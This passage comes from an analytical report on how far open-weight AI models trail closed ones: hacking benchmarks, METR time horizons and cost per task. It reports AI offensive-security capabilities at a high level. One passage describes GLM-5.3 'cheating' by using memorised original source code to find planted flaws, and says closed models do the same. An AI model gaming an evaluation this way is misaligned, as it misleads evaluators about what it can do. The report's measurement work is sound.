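This widens the score gap but doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. If models differed only in how reliably they complete each step, an open-weight model that truly matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks would also match it on long ones. So either GLM-5.2 was slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, by too little for AISI to notice, or the long exercise requires another ability in which GLM-5.2 is weaker.

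That something else could be the ability to plan over many hours, keep track of what has already been tried and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell from these results whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could no longer sustain a long plan.

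AISI treats the long exercise as weaker evidence, partly for this reason and partly because it has only a few such exercises, although the others gave broadly consistent results. One missing skill can also lower a model's score far more in the long exercise than in the short tasks, because the steps form a chain. A model that can't do step 12 gets no credit for being able to do steps 13 to 32, while the same weakness might make it fail one short task out of 70. Running the exercise ten times doesn't solve this problem, because the model faces the same obstacle each time.

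Some evidence suggests that part of the problem is reliability over long attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, reports that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one set. The newer Kimi K3 did better, and Irregular says it kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches. Clark sees the longer lag as a broader sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones, though one network exercise is weak evidence for such a general claim.

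AISI's method may make the lag look slightly too long. AISI didn't tune its prompts or software to get the best performance from the open-weight models, as a determined attacker probably would. It also ran them through outside hosting companies, which can introduce the errors Ihle warned about. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, used four hacking benchmarks that AISI had not written, and also found the model similar to Opus 4.6. Hosting faults or an odd choice of short tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the four-month figure.

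The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run, so an attacker could afford more attempts with them for the same money.

### Kimi K3: a large score gap and a short lag

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each.

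| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

As in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the US models ran with some of their safeguards switched off.

UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert the 44-point gap on ExploitBench into months, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which both institutes had matched to Opus 4.6 from February. It did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, which had scored 40.7% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it earlier in July. Closed models therefore probably passed Kimi K3's level between February and April, three to five months before its announcement. This estimate combines tests with slightly different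 settings, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report.

The score gap was so wide because the best closed models had improved sharply in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, was seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. AISI had warned that its lag figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

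Kimi K3 also completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, which would suggest a lag of just over three months. The average number of steps is a better basis for comparison, because a single success depends heavily on luck. A model with only a 3% chance per run would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

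The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but doesn't apply to open-weight models in general, because CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall.

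### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks in a modified version of its general index. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. The closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171.

The index's lag of six to seven months seems longer than AISI's four months on short tasks, but most of the difference comes from the date. AISI measured the time between two releases, while Mantell and Stewart counted back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. If it kept to that plan, the lag was much shorter when the weights came out:

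| Closed model | Cyber index score | Released or announced | Months before August 28 | Months before October 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | March 5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 165 | April 7 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | April 23 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

Mythos Preview was the first closed model to pass 160, or GPT-5.5 if only publicly available models count. Either way, GLM-5.3 was between four and five months behind when its weights were due, about the same lag as GLM-5.2 had on AISI's short tasks.

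This agreement is partly due to shared tests. When Epoch AI introduced the index in June, it included all four levels of AISI's short tasks, "The Last Ones" and another AISI network exercise, as well as ExploitBench. Some models' scores also depend on only a few tests. A separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks, which covered models up to February 2026, put open models 5.7 months behind, though the index also uses some of Lyptus's data.

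GLM-5.3 also showed that open-weight developers could match most of April's jump within months. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives Z.ai's score on ExploitBench as 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likewise compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with Mythos Preview's. On Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark by 84.5% to 83.8%. That lead means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the highest score that CyberGym's flawed questions allow.

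Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks, which probably helps explain the rapid improvement. A developer that concentrates on one field can shorten its lag there without catching up elsewhere. Some of the gain may also come from optimizing for the benchmarks.

### GLM-5.3 on longer attacks

Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, each with many stages that depend on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. GLM-5.3 may be better than GPT-5.2 at these scenarios, so this gap is a rough upper limit on the lag.

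The scores also suggest that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on long attacks. Even if it had completed its three scenarios on every run, its success rate would have been 23%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. This assumes that Irregular used the same scenarios and ran each one equally often.

A separate Irregular test found another problem with hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, it used the original code, which it had memorised in training and could compare with the altered version. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether memorisation makes the measured lag too long or too short.

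"The Last Ones" is becoming too easy a test to measure what the best closed models can do. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Both GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not yet tested other developers' models on it, so there was no open-weight score for comparison.

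## The length of task a model can complete: METR's time horizons

UK AISI found a longer lag on a 32-step network attack than on short hacking tasks, but it had only a few long exercises. The research group METR studies the effect of task length using more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability.

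METR has tested few open-weight models. Those released between December 2024 and November 2025 were roughly three to nine months behind closed ones. Mozilla used METR's data to put the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, but the newest open-weight model on METR's chart was ten months old by then.

### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR first pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

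log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β, so a model with a high β gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. At 50% success the log-odds are zero. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Solving for the human time gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

50% horizon = 2^(α / β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39) / β)

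Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.75. By the same curve, it should complete about a third of tasks that take a person 108 minutes.

A horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the model takes, which is usually much less time than a person needs. A model's success rate at its 50% horizon also varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time.

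### From a ratio of horizons to a lag

Horizons at the frontier have grown exponentially. If the closed frontier's horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/D) in m months. To find the lag, set that factor equal to the ratio between the closed and open-weight horizons and solve for m:

lag = D × log₂(closed horizon / open-weight horizon)

Mozilla estimates that closed models' time horizons are 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models, a gap of 0.80 doublings. It estimates a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Multiplying 0.80 by the closed models' 5.5 months gives the published lag of 4.4 months.

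Using the open-weight doubling time would give 3.1 months, which is the forward-looking lag if open-weight models keep up their own pace. Calculating the backward-looking lag requires the closed doubling time. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, which is a good reason to doubt that both rates will continue.

The closed doubling time is itself uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table applies several doubling times to Mozilla's ratio:

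| Estimate of the doubling time | Months | Lag for a ratio of 1.74 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, frontier since 2019 | 6.5 | 5.2 months |
| Mozilla, closed models | 5.5 | 4.4 months |
| METR, frontier since 2023 | 4.3 | 3.4 months |
| METR, frontier since 2024 | 2.9 | 2.3 months |

Mozilla says it used the Time Horizon 1.1 data, but METR's own rates since 2023 are faster with the same data. Mozilla may have fitted its line to all closed models rather than only those that set records. Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's analysis in several ways to allow for these errors, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

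### METR's tests of open-weight models

In June 2025, METR tested four DeepSeek models and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. It ran each model eight times on 131 of its longer tasks and added a set of very short ones. It concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as the closed frontier of late 2024.

METR published enough data to calculate the lag in months, though it didn't do so itself. The lags below count from the release of the first closed model whose time horizon was at least as long as the open model's. The last row uses figures from a comment on *How far behind are open models* and counts from Kimi K2 Thinking's release in early November.

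| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | Lag at 50% | 80% horizon | Lag at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | 18.2 months | 0.9 min | 18.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 3.4 months | 3.9 min | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 min | 3.0 months | 4.3 min | 4.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 min | 5.0 months | 5.3 min | 3.6 months |
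| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min | 5.7 months | 3.8 min | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 6.7 months | 15 min | 8.4 months |

Very small differences in time horizon can change these lags. DeepSeek-V3's 50% horizon was 15 seconds longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Treating the two as tied raises DeepSeek-V3's lag from 3.4 months to 6.2. Kimi K2 Thinking's 50% horizon was only a few minutes longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and treating those two as tied would raise Kimi K2 Thinking's lag at 50% to 8.4 months.

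The margins of error are much larger than that. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of DeepSeek-R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes. Judging by when closed models first passed 64 and 13 minutes, that range corresponds to a lag of anywhere from six weeks to more than 11 months. The true uncertainty in the lag is smaller because the models attempted mostly the same tasks, so their errors tend to move together, as they do on Epoch AI's index.

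The lags in the table grow during 2025, as they do in Ihle's study of 17 benchmarks. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because METR's horizons are one of the private benchmarks in that study.

METR also tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It added the model to its log without giving a time horizon, so the entry can't be used to calculate a lag. After Kimi K2 Thinking, every model that METR added up to May 2026 was closed.

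### One model, two lags

The 50% and 80% horizons can rank the same two models in opposite orders. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had a longer 50% horizon than DeepSeek-V3-0324, 31 minutes against 23, but a shorter 80% horizon, 3.8 minutes against 5.3. R1-0528's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the two fitted curves cross at about 12 minutes, so V3-0324 was more reliable only on tasks shorter than that.

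The difference matters more when converted to months. At a 50% success rate, R1-0528 had a longer time horizon than every closed model released before OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so its lag was 5.7 months. At 80%, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, already had a longer time horizon than R1-0528, so the lag was 8.5 months.

Some of this is probably noise. The 95% interval for R1-0528's 80% horizon runs from 1.1 to 11.5 minutes, which includes the 80% horizons of o1 and all the other DeepSeek models. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI models as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. All the DeepSeek models' 80% horizons and nearly all their 50% horizons are in that range, so a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the horizon.

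This flat stretch is also a problem for the conversion formula, which assumes that each doubling is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Counting from release dates avoids the problem because it depends only on which model has the longer horizon.

Which horizon to use depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who can easily check the work might accept a 50% success rate and run a cheap open-weight model several times, while someone who can't check it needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

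The choice of success rate also affects measurements of the closed frontier. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the earlier trend at 50% but close to it at 80%. An open-weight model that kept to the old trend would therefore seem to have fallen further behind at 50% than at 80%.

### What lies behind Mozilla's 4.4 months

Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR stopped adding new models to its chart in May 2026, so a September fit to METR's data couldn't include GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or any other open-weight model released that year.

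The ratio of 1.74 must therefore compare two trend lines, and the open-weight line extends well beyond its data. Mozilla gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Dividing that by 1.74 gives an open-weight horizon of about 7 hours, which is about seven times Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes.

Extending the line that far is risky because its slope depends heavily on where it begins. From Qwen2.5-72B to Kimi K2 Thinking, the open-weight horizon doubled every 3.9 months, matching Mozilla's rate. But much of that growth came in the three months between Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, the horizon doubled only every 8.6 months, more slowly than Mozilla's rate for closed models. Mozilla may have used other models or another method, but a trend based on so few releases can show open-weight models either catching up or falling behind.

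The ratio may still be about right. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, and METR's horizons used to double with every 5 points on that index. If that relationship still held, Claude Fable 5's horizon was about twice as long as Kimi K3's. This estimate supports a small gap, but it comes from Epoch AI's benchmarks, not METR's tasks.

Mozilla also draws advice from the ratio: either kind of model can handle tasks under eight hours, neither can handle tasks over twelve, and closed models have the advantage in between. But success rates fall too gradually with task length to support such sharp limits. With a β of 0.65, typical of the models METR tested in 2025, a ratio of 1.74 means that on a task midway between the two horizons, the closed model succeeds about 56% of the time and the open one about 44%. Both models would succeed on an eight-hour task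 only about half the time.

### Hosts, harnesses and a new version

Testing an open-weight model takes METR extra work because it first has to find a reliable hosting company that keeps no data. It then adjusts its harness to the model and runs about a thousand attempts, many of which it may have to repeat. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritizes models that matter for its work on risk. METR published a result for DeepSeek-V3 six months after the model's release.

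These difficulties are more likely to make the lag look too long than too short. METR ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and spent only about one working day per model trying to get the best performance from it, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It also limited each attempt to 2 million tokens for most of the models and 8 million for the two versions of R1. METR expected a higher limit to make a substantial difference only for Qwen2.5-72B, whose host was too unreliable for longer runs, so the 18-month lag is probably too long.

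When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it ran several closed models on the same tasks with the old and new software. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, those changes equal 1.2 and 1.8 months of progress. Only o3 and GPT-4o changed by more than chance would explain, and the effect on open-weight models could be larger or smaller.

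The move to Time Horizon 1.1 makes old open-weight results harder to use. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some because they were far from the frontier at release. Its published comparison has old and new estimates for seven models, all closed. Some of the estimates changed a lot, with GPT-5's horizon rising from 138 minutes to 214 and the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 falling from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

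Kimi K2 Thinking's 58-minute time horizon comes from the old version of METR's measurements. GPT-5's old horizon is 2.4 times as long, and its new one is 3.7 times as long. Using the new one adds 2.7 months to the lag calculated from the ratio, although neither model has changed.

### The shortage of long tasks

Closed models are now too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the tasks as nearly saturated.

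*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, that range covers almost 16 months of progress. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish any upper limit on the model's ability.

This problem affects the conversion formula more than it affects counting from release dates. The formula uses the horizon of today's best closed model, which is the least certain number on the chart. Counting from release dates only requires knowing when closed models passed the open-weight model's level. For example, an open-weight model with a five-hour horizon would be close to Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Uncertainty about newer closed models wouldn't affect that comparison.

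METR has since added much longer tasks. It published its updated results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, an open-weight model six months behind would have a horizon of about 13 hours, short enough for METR to measure with its older tasks.

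## Comparing models at equal cost

Most of the lags so far come from comparing the strongest open-weight model with the strongest closed one, whatever each costs to run. A company with a million emails to sort wants to know which model does the most for a given amount of money. Comparing models that way can give a different result, because the highest-scoring closed models are also among the most expensive.

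For a budget of B dollars per task, the score gap becomes:

score gap at budget B = best closed score at a cost of B or less − best open-weight score at a cost of B or less

If the result is negative, open-weight models lead at that price. At the end of July 2026, they led at three cents per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late August, a closed model matched the open-weight model that had led for less than half the cost, mainly because DeepSeek had raised its prices.

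### Price per token and cost per task

Developers charge by the token, so the cost of a task is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. Two models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same task, mostly because one writes more reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it answers. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of a run in its tests.

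Open-weight models often use more reasoning tokens than closed ones. On one set of text tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 used 22 million reasoning tokens, while Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 9 million. Kimi's reasoning would therefore be cheaper only if each token cost less than about 40% as much as one of Gemini's.

The cost of a query also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared Alibaba's small Qwen-3.5-9B with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which has the same price per input token and a higher price per output token. Qwen still cost 29% more per query because it split the same input into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers.

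Price per token can also exaggerate a real cost advantage. *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (Axios, 2026) compared 28 cents for output from DeepSeek's V4 Flash with $25 for the same amount from Claude Opus 4.8. Opus cost about 89 times as much by that measure, but about 60 times as much per task on the Artificial Analysis index.

### CAISI's two findings on DeepSeek

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in capability and also compared its cost with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

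To choose the American model, CAISI excluded any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Both rules may have helped DeepSeek. Because V4 Pro did better on public benchmarks than on private ones, the first rule could have excluded cheap American models that matched it on unfamiliar work. The second could have excluded models that cost more per token but used so few tokens that they cost less per task.

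CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. It left out PortBench, its private programming test, because its method for comparing costs couldn't handle partial scores, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. It ran V4 Pro on its own rented servers but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's published prices:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
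|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Cached input is text that the model has already processed at an earlier step. V4 Pro charged more than twice as much for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input, so which model was cheaper depended on the kind of work. Suppose that both models use the same number of tokens:

| Invented job | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
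|---|---|---|
| Short question (2,000 tokens of new input, 500 of output) | $0.0052 | $0.0038 |
| Long task with tools (400,000 of new input, 19.6 million cached, 300,000 of output) | $2.02 | $3.12 |

V4 Pro costs 39% more for the short question and 35% less for the long task. The price lists alone could therefore produce a spread like the one CAISI found, although the two models surely used different numbers of tokens too.

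CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, had been less favorable. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek-V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, so DeepSeek's model cost about 54% more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. The change by May doesn't show a trend among open-weight models, because each finding compares one pair of models at one month's prices. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 doesn't compare costs.

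### Tasks that both models solve

The UK's AI Security Institute, which found open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. It also gave the cost of a 100-million-token run in its simulated company network:

| | Cost per task that both always solved | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about $85 |
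| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | about $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much per task as Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost about a 45th as much as Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

Comparing spending only on tasks that both models solve ensures that they did the same work. But it leaves out the money spent on failures, and a weaker model fails more often. In an invented example, the stronger model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the weaker one solves 40 of those 80. On each task they both solve, the stronger model spends $1 and the weaker one 50 cents. The stronger model spends $2 on each of the 40 tasks that only it can solve and $3 on each of its 20 failures. The weaker model spends $2 on each of its 60 failures.

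| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task that both solve | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Total spent on all 100 tasks | $180 | $140 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.25 | $3.50 |

The weaker model appears to cost half as much on the shared tasks, but it actually costs 56% more per success. Expensive failures do occur in practice. *OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models often used large numbers of tokens on problems they almost never solved.

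This bias is probably small in CAISI's and AISI's figures, because both compared models with similar success rates. It is also far too small to reverse the result for V4-Pro, which would have to spend at least 43 times as much on failures as on each success before it cost as much as Opus 4.5. The bias would matter much more in a comparison between a cheap open-weight model and the closed frontier.

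### Paying for another attempt

A cheap model can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time fails twice in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so two runs raise its chance of success to 51%. Five runs raise it to 83%. If the user stops after the first success, allowing two runs costs on average only 1.7 times as much as allowing one, because the second run is unnecessary 30% of the time.

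Two open-weight models in METR's older data, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, can be compared in this way with closed models released at about the same time. Applied to the fitted success curves, the formula suggests that two runs of the open model would usually be enough to match the closed one, and would still cost less. The exception is Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that Opus completes half the time.

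The calculation assumes that a model's failures are independent, and METR's results for individual tasks contradict that. On tasks above a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking failed almost every time, while the closed models sometimes succeeded. More attempts don't help much with a task that is beyond the model's ability.

The error can be large. At its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks. It always solved half of the rest and always failed the other half. If it solved the mixed third about half the time, a second run would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, while the formula gives 75%. Whenever some tasks are harder for a model than others, putting its average success rate into the formula overstates how much retries help.

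The user also needs a way to recognize a correct answer, because picking one of several attempts at random is no better than running the model once. In programming, automated tests can often identify a correct answer, and in a hacking challenge, an attempt succeeds if the model finds the hidden text. With a legal memo, someone has to read each attempt. If that takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, it adds $10 per attempt, and the difference between 28 cents and a dollar hardly matters.

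An unreliable check limits how much retries can achieve. If a model is right 30% of the time, and the check approves every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a right answer that is approved and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that is approved. The first approved answer is therefore right only 81% of the time, however many times the user retries.

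Retries are most worrying when attackers use them, because attackers can easily see whether an attack has worked. At AISI's prices, one attempt with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 44 with V4-Pro. If each V4-Pro attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 44 would succeed about 90% of the time. But a model that lacks a necessary skill would fail all 44, and repeated failures on a defended network might alert the defenders.

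### Which side leads at a given budget

Several groups publish charts of score against cost. A model is on the chart's Pareto frontier if no other model scores higher without costing more. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) found that nine of the 13 models on such a frontier in April were open-weight. That chart used prices rather than cost per task, which the company introduced in June.

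To calculate cost per task, Artificial Analysis divides the total cost of running a model on each benchmark in its index by the number of tasks, then weights the result the same way as the benchmark's score. Failed tasks therefore count towards the cost, unlike in CAISI's and AISI's comparisons. In June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at 4 cents per task, GPT-5.5 scored 55 at 99 cents, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78. Closed models were therefore clearly ahead for a buyer willing to spend a dollar per task, but a buyer limited to 4 cents couldn't use them.

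DeepSeek's new V4 Flash scored 50 on July 31, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost per task about 60% lower than Luna's, even though OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%. DeepSeek hadn't yet published the weights. V4 Flash was also unusually cheap among open-weight models. Willison describes a chart on which Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and others with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much.

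DeepSeek raised its prices in mid-August. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives the figures after the rise:

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 52 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 52 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Open | 53 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 57 | $0.40 |

Among these four models, a closed one leads at 5 cents and at 40 cents. DeepSeek leads by one point between 25 and 40 cents. Kimi K3 also scored 57, but The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* lists its cost as 86 cents, more than twice that of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

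Open-weight models also led only in a narrow range of budgets on Arena's chart for August 13, which covers different tasks. Arena (2026) rates models on work that visitors give to AI agents, using signals such as whether the agent finishes the job. GLM-5.2, at 21 cents per task, was the only open-weight model on the Pareto frontier. Luna was the best choice below that price, and from 38 cents upwards, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.8 Max and then American models did better.

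A fair chart has to include each model at several levels of reasoning effort, because a lower setting may be the best use of a small budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this by joining a model's results at different levels with a line. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives 1 cent per task for Luna and 22 cents for V4 Flash, but Luna is on its low setting and V4 Flash on its maximum, so the figures don't show what the same score costs on each model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a study of 21,730 test runs by AI agents, found that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most cases.

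The harness can change the cost even more. DeepSeek V3 scored 17.8% on the CORE-Bench Hard test for $25.26 with one harness and 8.9% for 76 cents with another, according to Princeton University's *DeepSeek V3*. The university has since paused adding new models to its leaderboard, so the leaderboard can't show where open-weight models lead now.

### List prices, hosting costs and subsidies

All these comparisons use list prices, which can change suddenly. The next table shows what the long task from the earlier example costs at each of DeepSeek's successive prices for V4 Pro. The same task costs $3.12 with GPT-5.4 mini at CAISI's prices. The April row comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026).

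| V4 Pro's price per million tokens in 2026 | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | $1.74 | $0.145 | $3.48 | $4.58 |
| May 1, used by CAISI | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $2.02 |
| After a 75% cut | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.51 |
| From August 16, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | $1.29 |
| From August 16, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $2.58 |

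The cost of the same work varied ninefold in four months. The blog survival8 (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that DeepSeek made its 75% price cut permanent on May 24. If CAISI had used those prices, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini across all seven benchmarks. The lower prices lasted until August. At the new peak prices, AISI's $1.19 network run would cost about $4 to $14, still far below $85 for Opus.

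Closed developers also use temporary prices. According to the newsletter The Signal, Google is selling Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price until December 31. The model's cost per task will double on January 1 without any change in its performance.

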